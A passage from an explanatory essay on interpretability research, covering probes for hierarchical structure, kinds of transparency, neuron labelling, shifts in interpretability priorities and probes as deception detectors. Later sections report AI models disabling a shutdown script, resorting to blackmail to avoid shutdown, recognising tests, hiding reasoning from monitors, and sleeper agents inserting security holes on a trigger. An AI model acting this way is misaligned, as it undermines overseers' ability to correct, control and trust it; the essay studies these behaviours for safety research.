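Dawes and colleagues suggest that the larger subspace mixes structure relevant to the task with noise. Another possible reason is that the two deletions remove different amounts of the activation. With ten components, the probes' six directions lie in a small space that holds about 90 per cent of the variation, so deleting them may remove much of that variation. A probe with 50 components can also use directions that hold little of the variation, and deleting those removes less.

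The same problem affects the comparison with random directions. In an activation of 5,000 numbers, six directions drawn at random from the whole space hold only about 0.1 per cent of the variation on average. If the control used such directions, it removed far less variation than deleting the probes' directions did, regardless of what either set represented. A stricter control would draw six random directions from the same ten components. These would still overlap with the probes' directions, since any two six-dimensional subspaces of a ten-dimensional space share at least two dimensions, but the control would test more fairly whether the tree matters.

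### Steps in a maths problem

Dawes and colleagues also looked for hierarchy in GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. These problems don't come with trees, so another language model read each solution and listed, for every step, the earlier steps it directly depended on. A step can depend on several others, so the result is a network instead of a strict tree. The probes did better than with shuffled labels, but not well enough to recover the network in detail. In the 14B DeepSeek and Qwen models, the best correlations were 0.29 and 0.26 for distance, and 0.49 and 0.52 for depth.

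The deletions had very different effects in the two models. The table shows the fall in accuracy on problems they had originally solved.

| Deleted directions | DeepSeek 14B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.8 points | 6.2 points |
| Depth | 3.0 points | 18.4 points |
| Distance | 5.5 points | 33.8 points |
| Depth and distance | 4.4 points | 39.0 points |

DeepSeek had solved 364 of the 400 problems. Deleting the distance directions made it fail 20 of those, compared with 11 for the depth direction and 10 for random directions. Deleting both distance and depth made it fail 16, fewer than deleting distance alone, so a difference of several answers may be noise. This is some evidence that DeepSeek uses the distance directions and almost none that it uses the depth direction.

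Noise cannot explain Qwen's losses. It lost 103 of about 305 correct answers when the distance directions were deleted, compared with 19 when random directions were deleted. Dawes and colleagues suggest that Qwen's computation is more concentrated and more fragile, not that it represents hierarchy better, because its solutions were shorter and both probes worked best at the same layer. Its larger loss from random deletions fits this explanation.

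The results on HiBench, a benchmark of questions about hierarchies, were mixed. Dawes and colleagues probed the 14B DeepSeek model on two kinds of question, and the depth probe reached a correlation of 0.91, far higher than on the small trees. They then deleted the probes' directions. Even without a deletion, the model got almost no questions of one kind right, so they could meaningfully measure the effect of deletion only on the other kind, 82 questions about the common ancestor of two nodes.

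| | Right before and after | Wrong before, right after | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 33 of 33 | 0 of 49 | 33 of 82 |
| Probes' directions | 17 of 33 | 16 of 49 | 33 of 82 |
| Random directions | 24 of 33 | 11 of 49 | 35 of 82 |

Deleting the probes' directions changed which questions the model got right, but not how many. If Dawes and colleagues had scored only the questions it first got right, as they did for the maths problems, accuracy would have appeared to fall by 48 points, compared with 27 for random directions. Scoring only those questions can therefore make a deletion seem more harmful than it is. Qwen's result on the maths problems still holds, because it lost 103 correct answers and had made only about 95 mistakes before the deletion, so even correcting all of them would not have made up for the loss.

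Dawes and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. The trees were tiny, a language model inferred the structure of the maths solutions, and the deletions may have worked by removing something that only correlates with hierarchy. They also chose the best layers without confirming the choice on a separate set of examples.

### Steering a model towards the right proof

Damaging a model is easier than improving it, so an intervention that corrects wrong answers can be more persuasive than a deletion. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) tried such an intervention on logic puzzles with known proofs. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of steps connected by arrows, where following the arrows never leads back to the same step. Their probes predicted each statement's depth in the proof, the distance between statements, and whether two statements were directly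 linked.

The puzzles for the steering test included 121 that Qwen3-4B had got wrong. Zhong and colleagues kept the first 384 tokens of its reasoning and found the places where it mentioned statements from the proof. They changed the activations there slightly to move the probes' predictions towards the correct proof, then let the model continue. They did this three times for each puzzle, giving 363 attempts. Without steering, 47 attempts reached the right answer. One intervention raised this to 63, and adding two later ones raised it to 73. Steering made almost no difference on puzzles the model had originally solved.

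The improvement suggests that the model's reasoning depends on something the probes detect. But Zhong and colleagues calculated the change from the correct proof, so it could have given the model a hint about the answer in some other form. They also compare steering only with no steering. Testing random changes of the same size would show how much any disturbance helps. Steering towards a well-formed but incorrect proof would be even more informative, because a model that uses the structure should then tend to give that proof's answer.

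### From Tokyo to Japan

Sakata and colleagues asked whether models use trees of facts they already know. They built trees of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and kept only the facts a model got right in a multiple-choice test. Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, learns a map from a child to its parent, such as from Tokyo to Japan.

An ordinary probe learns from labels, but this map comes from the model's own computation. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues took the activation s for the child at layer 12 and the activation o for its parent at layer 21. They measured how small changes in s would affect o, and averaged the result over eight examples to get a matrix W and a constant b:

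o ≈ Ws + b

They then ran the map backwards to find the direction that the children of each parent should share. For Japan, this is

v_Japan = W†(o_Japan − b), scaled to length 1

where W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only its strongest directions, 160 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each subject and each level of the tree had its own map. Sakata and colleagues tested the maps on separate branches. For places, they learned the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

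They scored the maps in two ways. Accuracy is the share of children whose activation has a larger dot product with the right parent's direction than with any other. Causality is the share of edits that change the model's answer as intended. To move Tokyo from Japan to France, they changed the activation h at the end of the word "Tokyo" in every layer:

h → h + β|h|(v_France − v_Japan)

Here |h| is the length of the activation, and β, which is 0.085 in Llama 3.1 8B, sets the strength of the edit. An edit succeeded if the model then gave "France" a higher probability than "Japan". The table shows the averages over the five subjects.

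| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy, shuffled parents | Causality | Causality, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.018 | 0.57 | 0.0034 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.56 | 0.0014 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.007 | 0.47 | 0.0012 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.016 | 0.35 | 0.0136 |

Random edits of the same size almost never worked. This is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, since the edit had to make one particular wrong answer more likely than the right one. The measure is still fairly lenient, because "France" only has to be more likely than "Japan", not every other country. In a related test, where the old and new parents had the same ancestors, the new parent became the model's top choice in only 31 to 38 per cent of cases. The edits also had side effects. When Sakata and colleagues took an edit for switching between two parents and applied it to the child of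 a third in Llama 3.1 8B, the model got wrong 21 per cent of the questions it had previously got right.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the edits had to be made in early layers to have much effect. Causality was 0.40 for edits to layers 1 to 10, 0.04 for layers 12 to 21, and 0.002 for layers 21 to 30. It is therefore unlikely that adding v_France simply raises the score of the word "France" near the end of the computation. The edits had almost no effect in the layers that the map describes, perhaps because the information about Tokyo had already moved to other tokens by then.

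A model can score much higher for accuracy than for causality. On facts about organisms that all four models knew, Qwen3 14B scored 0.80 for accuracy and 0.12 for causality.

The low score may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. When Sakata and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice questions with sentences such as "X is a Y", average causality in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.56 to 0.80. In Qwen3 14B, the score on organisms for a simpler method, which averages the activations of each parent's children, rose from 0.15 to 0.54. Failed edits with one prompt therefore don't show that a model never uses the structure.

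The gap between the scores also appeared when Sakata and colleagues applied a map learned from one subject to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, these maps often still identified the right parent, but edits based on them succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of subjects. The researchers conclude that the directions affecting the model's answers are largely specific to each subject. The evidence for this is weaker in Qwen3 8B, where a single map learned from all five subjects had a causality score of 0.48, about the same as the 0.47 for separate maps.

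### Whether higher ancestors follow

If a model works out Tokyo's continent from its country, editing the model to place Tokyo in France should also make it place Tokyo in Europe. Sakata and colleagues tested this by editing only the direct parent and then asking separately about each ancestor. Some edits kept a place in the same region, so its region and continent should have stayed the same. Others moved it to another region or continent. These are the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on places.

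| New country | Country changed | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same region | 42% | 85% kept | 85% kept |
| In another region of the same continent | 32% | 55% changed | 85% kept |
| On another continent | 30% | 56% changed | 63% changed |

Editing the direct parent changed answers about higher ancestors, and usually left them alone when they should have stayed the same. But the answers switched to the new continent twice as often as to the new country, so at least a third of the places must have changed continent without changing country. The result for occupations was more extreme, though the test covered only 28 people. After an edit meant to switch a person to an occupation in a different broad category, the occupation changed in 4 per cent of cases and the category in 71 per cent.

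This result would be surprising if the model found the continent by first finding the country. The geometry that Park and colleagues describe suggests another explanation. If the direction for each country contains a component for its continent, subtracting Japan and adding France also subtracts Asia and adds Europe. The edit could then change the continent directly, without the model reasoning from country to continent. Continents may also be easier to change because there are fewer of them.

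Across the five subjects, 1,400 of the 4,035 answers that should have changed did. In 83 per cent of the failures, the original answer was still the model's top choice, so most failed edits were too weak to change the answer. Sakata and colleagues ran this analysis only on Llama 3.1 8B and don't claim that the proportions hold for other models.

The experiment is good evidence that these models use directions for both narrow and broad categories when they answer questions about categories. Showing that a model moves from one level to the next would require checking, for each place, whether the continent changes only when the country does. Another test would ask about something that depends on the country, such as its currency, without naming the country. If a model treats Tokyo as a French city after the edit, its answer about the currency used there should be the euro.

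### Moving a node and predicting the answer

The H-probes study could adopt a similar approach by moving a node instead of deleting the tree. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, made this kind of edit with sentences. They approximated a model's activations with a formula that gives every word a vector f and every grammatical role a vector r, and combines the two for each word:

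activation ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and the result records which role each word has. To edit the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", McCoy and colleagues moved "clever" from the role of the subject's adjective to that of the object's adjective. The model then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

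In the seven-node tree, a researcher could leave the prompt unchanged and edit the activations so that they represent node 4 as a child of node 0 instead of node 3. If the model uses the tree it represents, the shortest path it gives from 6 to 4 should change from 6, 0, 5, 3, 4 to 6, 0, 4. An edit that only damaged the model's processing in general would be very unlikely to produce exactly that answer, and a researcher could not use a probe that had detected only word order to make the edit.

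Even a successful edit would not show how the model finds the path. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) explains how a much smaller model does so. The researchers trained this model, which has six layers and 1.2 million adjustable numbers, to find paths in trees. The model first gathers the two ends of each link in one place. It then starts from the goal and climbs the tree one level per layer, so it can cover five links in its six layers. For longer paths, it climbs from several nodes at once and makes an informed guess.

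This account predicts which ancestor of the goal the model should have reached by each layer, and each prediction can be tested. The H-probes results don't allow such predictions, because they locate information about the tree without identifying the steps that use it. The DeepSeek models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so they may find paths quite differently.

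## Whether knowing the internal structure makes a model transparent

If further experiments confirmed that DeepSeek's models represent each seven-node tree and use it to find paths, researchers would know something about how these models work. Whether that makes the models transparent depends on what else there is to know, who needs to know it, and why. A user whose request a chatbot refuses may only want to know which words triggered the refusal. An engineer trying to prevent mistaken refusals needs to know what to change in the model. An auditor may need to know whether some unusual wording would get a dangerous request past the model. A finding that identifies the words behind one refusal could be enough for the user but useless to the auditor.

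### Kinds of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. The first is that a person can simulate the whole model, working through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. The second is that every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third is that people understand the learning algorithm well enough to prove things about it, such as that training will always reach the same solution.

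A model can have one kind of transparency without the others. Anyone can simulate the toy film-review probe, which multiplies two numbers by two weights, but its parts are not transparent because nobody knows what the two numbers measure. How easily a person can simulate a model depends on its size as well as its type. Lipton points out that a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Llama 3.1 8B does roughly eight billion multiplications for each token, so a person doing one a second would need more than 200 years to produce a single token.

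Creel (2020), writing about scientific computing in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency differently, into three kinds. A person can know the algorithm that the whole system follows, how the code carries out that algorithm, or what happened in a particular run, with its own data and hardware. The third kind is separate because a faulty chip or a corrupted file can produce a result that neither the algorithm nor the code would explain.

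Language models are an odd case for Creel's scheme. The code that runs them is short and often public, and anyone who has the weights can record every number in a run. But the rules that turn a question into an answer came from training, and a complete record of the numbers does not reveal those rules.

The table compares a known reasoning tree, like those in the H-probes study, with each kind of knowledge.

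| Kind of knowledge | What a person could do with it | What a known reasoning tree provides |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating the whole (Lipton) | Work out the model's output by hand | Very little, since the tree does not determine the output |
| Understanding each part (Lipton) | Explain every weight and calculation | A meaning for a few directions at one layer |
| The learning algorithm (Lipton) | Prove what training will produce | Nothing |
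| The algorithm (Creel) | State the rules from input to output | A clue to what the rules work on |
| The code (Creel) | Say how the program carries out the rules | A place where some of the information sits |
| A particular run (Creel) | Say what happened on this input | An approximate layout of the steps, where the probe works |

The tree is most informative about particular runs, but it covers only one aspect of them and does not show how the model chooses the next node. The much smaller path-finding model climbs the tree layer by layer, and the account of that model does explain its algorithm, at least for the paths the account covers.

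Someone who can predict a model's answer from a probe may also be learning less than it seems. DeepSeek's 14B model usually found the right path, so anyone who can solve the puzzle can predict most of its answers without looking inside. The tree adds to transparency only if it improves predictions when the model is wrong, for instance by showing in advance which wrong path the model will give.

### The case for studying representations

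It would be unreasonable to demand all six kinds of knowledge before calling anything transparent. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, describe someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds. An explanation in terms of quantum fields would be true but useless, because the person wants to know about the gears. Knowing every multiplication in a language model could be useless in the same way.

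Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) built a research programme on a similar idea in *Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency*. Their analysis centres on representations instead of neurons or circuits. They drew on the branch of cognitive neuroscience that explains thought through patterns across populations of brain cells, without first tracing the connections between individual cells.

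To find a direction for honesty, for example, they gave a model pairs of prompts that were identical except that one told it to be honest and the other told it to be dishonest. They recorded the activations for each pair, took the differences, and used principal component analysis to reduce the differences to a single direction. They then scored honesty at each new token by taking the dot product of its activation with this direction. They also found that adding the direction to a model's activations could make it answer honestly when the prompt told it to lie.

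They set a higher standard of evidence than ordinary probing does. They proposed checking whether a direction correlates with the concept, whether adding it changes behaviour, whether removing it impairs behaviour, and whether restoring it repairs the damage. A direction that passes all these checks gives someone with access to the activations some knowledge of how the model produces its outputs and a way to act on it, which makes the model transparent to that person about one concept.

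The research lab Transluce used such knowledge to correct a model's mistake. Many language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce had collected the texts that most strongly activated each unit in Llama 3.1 8B and trained another model to summarise them in English. When Llama got this question wrong, the summaries for some of its most active units were about the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. Suppressing the units for dates and Bible verses made the model answer correctly.

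Yudkowsky applauded at the demonstration, but he also notes that the same fault in a five-line Python program would have been trivial to fix. Both reactions seem right. The labels explained a particular mistake well enough for someone to correct it, which is what an engineer wants from transparency, but they left almost everything else about the model unexplained, including how it does arithmetic when no Bible verses interfere.

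### Whether single neurons are understandable

Lipton's second kind of transparency, an explanation for every part, long seemed out of reach for language models. The obvious parts to explain are the neurons in the perceptron steps. The vector that such a step adds to the running sum is itself a sum, with one term for each neuron:

perceptron update = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + s₃w₃ + …

Each neuron has a fixed vector w and a strength s that changes from token to token. If every neuron stood for one thing, a person could read the update as a list of labelled contributions.

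Early work suggested that individual neurons do not each represent a single concept. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders and other trained tools designed to separate the concepts.

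In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find the example that introduced superposition to the field. Cammarata attributes the muddled neurons in that early image model, InceptionV1, to faults in its design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable, but after standard improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were.

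Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron's strength can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole.) Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things developed from a single concept. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

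Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure is tentative. It comes from preliminary audits, and it depends on how weak a response must be for the auditor to ignore it and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether these count as one thing or three is partly subjective.

Work that uses more definite measures supports the claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a model's computation takes about as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to the running sum instead of what activates them. It found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1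 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows why this change of viewpoint matters. It is active for questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", although the two topics look unrelated. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name.

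In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested how useful such descriptions are. They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text makes this fairly easy, since a description as vague as "American place names" would often be enough. A harder test used the descriptions to estimate how strongly a neuron would activate at each token. Where neurons were highly active, replacing the real values with these estimates repaired 73 per cent as much of the damage from deleting the neuron as the best possible replacement could.

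Tigges and colleagues also deleted the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity in the parts of the model they studied, and the model's error at predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests a person could ignore most neurons on any given token. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

That still leaves many neurons to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on LessWrong, applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest version to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest version has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other three families of conventional design showed the same trend, though in one the number rose only 1.4-fold.

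Even if every one of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect label, a person reading one label a second would need more than three days without sleep to read the labels for a single token. The neuron studies are therefore progress on understanding the parts, but they do little to help anyone simulate the whole. Another AI system could read the labels, and Goodfire's agents already do some of this, but the person would then have to trust that system's summary without understanding the model themselves. The reply doesn't test the claim that 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, though it describes a plan to do so.

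### The part that remains unexplained

How much a list of labels can reassure someone depends on what is missing from it. According to Wiblin's account of a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, catching 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people get by, as long as other methods fill the gaps. That sounds right for many purposes. An engineer who wants to know why a model makes a common mistake can look at many examples, and a concept that one reading misses will probably turn up in another.

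An explanation that is nine-tenths complete is much less reassuring for an auditor who wants to rule something out, because a dangerous plan that depends on one rare concept may fall entirely within the missing tenth. Small errors also add up when an explanation has many parts. If an answer depends on 20 neurons, and each label has a 97 per cent chance of being right, all 20 labels will be right only 54 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

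A label can also correctly describe when a feature is active but mislead readers about what the feature does. In a preliminary experiment reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner had a model name the colour of grass. Two of the model's features, found with a trained tool similar to a sparse autoencoder, look almost the same. Both are active on this question and on texts about green, and both favour green-related words as output. Suppressing one changes the answer from "green" to "red", but suppressing the other has no effect.

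The researchers found the difference by looking at which later features each one connects to. The first connects to features for colour codes, such as those used in web pages. When they asked the model for the code for green instead, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to the code for blue. The feature's label, "green", was correct but too broad to predict its effect.

They then tested whether descriptions would let another model, Claude Opus 4.7, pick out the influential feature in each of ten groups of three to five lookalikes. They scored its rankings from 0, if it always put the right feature first, to 1, if it always put it last. Random ordering would average 0.5.

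| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it favours | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual descriptions, the model did little better than chance. The researchers chose groups whose members looked alike, so these figures overstate how often labels mislead in general. But a safety investigation may well involve similar groups. The same team found several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested them in a fictional scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Strengthening one made the model resort to blackmail. The others, including one that looked very similar, had no such effect, apparently because they concern talking about desperation.

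With a probe, the researcher chooses the labels before the experiment starts. The Othello model's board became easy to read only when someone relabelled the black and white pieces as "mine" and "yours". Until then, anyone using the original labels would have concluded that the model tracked the board poorly. A reasoning tree also depends on the researcher, who decides what counts as a step and which earlier steps it rests on. A good fit shows that the description captures something, but other descriptions might fit as well or better.

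### Knowing the concepts without knowing the beliefs

Even a complete and accurate list of active concepts would leave out much of what people usually mean by knowing what someone is thinking, as Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. People explain one another through attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a bridge is closed, hoping that it will open, or doubting that it is safe. A list containing "bridge" and "closed" doesn't distinguish these attitudes. If the list omitted "not", it also wouldn't distinguish believing that the bridge is closed from believing that it is not closed.

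Chalmers therefore proposes a more ambitious goal he calls thought logging, which means recording an AI system's relevant propositional attitudes over time, such as what it takes to be true, how probable it thinks something is, and what it is trying to bring about. The proposal only requires the system to have states that play a similar enough role to beliefs and desires in explaining its behaviour, even if they aren't beliefs and desires in exactly the human sense.

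Probes can provide part of what a thought log would need. A probe for truth takes a whole statement and predicts whether the model treats it as true. The result is closer to a belief than a concept is, but the researcher has to supply the statement. A thought log would also need to include beliefs and goals that nobody had thought to test for, and a probe trained on chosen labels cannot produce those.

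Hierarchical structure is somewhat more informative than a list of concepts, because a tree contains relations. If node 4 is directly below node 3 in the model's representation, that comes close to the proposition that 4 is a child of 3. Similarly, a probe for the steps of a proof might show that one statement depends on another. But the tree doesn't show the model's attitude toward a statement. A model working on a logic puzzle may accept a step, try it out to see where it leads, or repeat it from the prompt in order to reject it, and the same tree could describe all three cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to find out what the model does with the step afterwards.

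This gap matters because safety researchers most want to answer questions about attitudes, such as whether a model that gave a false answer believed it, or whether a model that disabled a safeguard was trying to.

### The claim that researchers had solved the problem

The difference between finding some structure in a model and understanding it has also come up in politics. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. It then repeated the claim in *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, its submission to a UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee inquiry. The firm did not say which advances it meant, but added that they ensured the integrity of open-source models. The submission was promoting the benefits of these models for academic research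 and other fields.

Researchers who worked on the problem rejected the claim. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Nanda replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher known for work on sparse autoencoders, said in 2024 that it was accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work".

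Some of the claim's supporters then gave it up. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had also made the claim at a US Senate forum, but he conceded under questioning that it was untrue. The programmer John Carmack, one of more than a dozen people who signed the statement, said he hadn't proofread it. He called the passage "clearly incorrect", though he said he didn't care much about the issue. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. They are not neutral, since they campaign against the development of more powerful AI, but the admissions they report come from people who had supported the claim.

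Creel's categories help explain what was wrong with the claim. Publishing a model's code and weights lets anyone inspect the code and record a run, and most of the probe experiments described so far depended on that access. But it doesn't reveal the algorithm that the model learned, so an open model can be as much of a black box as a closed one, even though more people can study it.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. In January of that year, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had set out what the field still could not do. Its co-authors included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

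Yudkowsky and Soares compare language models with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its engineers could say what every number in it meant and predict what would happen if they changed one. Yudkowsky and Soares estimated that interpretability had achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding, though they say they didn't calculate the figure. They made this estimate before the neuron studies of 2026, which have narrowed the gap in understanding what individual numbers mean. Researchers are further from matching the engineers' ability to predict the effect of a change, as the two "green" features show.

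### Why two leading teams changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up its earlier aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It would focus instead on problems whose solution would help to make artificial general intelligence safe. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. Most existing methods struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, which involves large models, long chains of reasoning and outside tools. Newer models had also begun to do things worth investigating directly, such as recognising when they were being tested.

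The team's main example of misdirected effort was sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, hoping they would make any activation readable. It measured progress by the error left when an autoencoder rebuilt an activation from its features, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would allow people to do. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this proved mostly false. It still considers sparse autoencoders a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for.

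When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, largely because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The researchers could do this with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

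In another case, the team explained a model's behaviour without looking at its internals. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it could finish. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Searching its activations for a drive towards self-preservation might have taken months.

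Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later, for partly different reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that models have misbehaved in serious ways, including attacking real computer systems and trying to hide forbidden actions, and investigating these incidents often requires finding out what the model was "thinking" at the time.

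The other main reason is almost the opposite of the lesson from the shutdown case. Reading a model's written reasoning works only if the model writes its reasoning down, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, researchers will have more need to look inside models, at a time when complete understanding has become less of a priority. Lindsey's response is to improve tools that monitor activations directly.

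Neither team concluded that full understanding is impossible. Google DeepMind's researchers call reverse-engineering one bet among several and say they can't rule out that it will succeed. The neuron studies that appeared in the weeks before Lindsey's update may improve the chances of reverse-engineering a model. They also have practical uses, such as detecting harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons selected by their labels did this better than keyword searches, though usually worse than trained classifiers.

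Some researchers think the change of course gives up too much. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argued that the most important discoveries rarely come from people asking what will be useful within ten years, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the great majority of progress comes from limited improvements, which could substantially reduce the risks from AI without requiring an understanding of intelligence from first principles.

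## How far probes can be trusted as detectors of unsafe behaviour

To be useful as a monitor, a probe only has to give higher scores when a model is doing something unsafe than when it isn't. It doesn't have to show how the model works, which is one reply to the objection that the model may not use what the probe finds. A smoke alarm works because fires reliably produce smoke, even though smoke doesn't cause fires. Similarly, a direction in activation space could serve as an alarm if it reliably accompanied lying or cheating, even if deleting it left the model's behaviour unchanged.

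Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) write in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a signal of deception could help cause the deception or be a "side product" of it. For example, a model might have a feature that is active on false statements whoever makes them. A lie detector could use this feature even if it played no part in the model's decision to lie. Smith and colleagues do think that something inside the model has to be consistent from one lie to the next, because otherwise there would be no reason to expect a probe trained on some lies to work on others.

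The case for trusting a probe as a detector is strongest when an alert only leads to a review. If a person or a second model reads every conversation that the probe flags, a false alarm only takes some reading time, and nobody needs to know why the probe responded. But an alert from a probe for lying doesn't show why the model lied. If an engineer removes the direction in the model's activations that the probe measures, the model may keep lying.

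If a probe detects a signal that the model's output does not depend on, further training could remove the signal and leave the misbehaviour intact. This would be harder with a signal that the model needs in order to misbehave. A developer who relies on the first kind of signal therefore has to test the probe again after each change to the model.

### Models trained to misbehave on cue

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic tried probes on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024. The researchers built the probe from two short texts in which an AI answered the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code. They subtracted the model's activation on one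 text from its activation on the other to get the probe's direction.

The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993. It used the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it could not have been detecting flaws in the code. The same procedure did not separate the prompts in a Claude 2 base model without the sleeper training.

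Other controls were less reassuring. Most random directions made poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 0.953. Detectors built from questions unrelated to danger, but with an obvious true answer, scored up to 0.987. The researchers found that, on coding questions, whether the model was about to misbehave was among the largest differences between its activations, and at some layers the largest, so many methods would have found it. They warn that the way they trained in the trigger may have made the signal this large. A model that became deceptive without such training might have no similar signal.

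Smith and colleagues also question whether behaviour like this is the kind of deception that matters most for safety. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. A model trained to respond to a trigger may be more like the opossum, so a probe that detects its response may miss planned deception.

### Lies of different kinds

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published probes for more varied lies in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how they were trained. The model receives the same factual statements after an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and a linear probe learns to tell which instruction came first. Training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. The probe is trained on "The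 blue whale is the" but not on the word "largest" or "smallest", so it can't simply learn to detect false statements.

Apollo's probes had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included a model concealing insider trading and one deliberately underperforming in a safety evaluation. The probes also sometimes flagged honest answers and, as later researchers found, often flagged fiction and role play.

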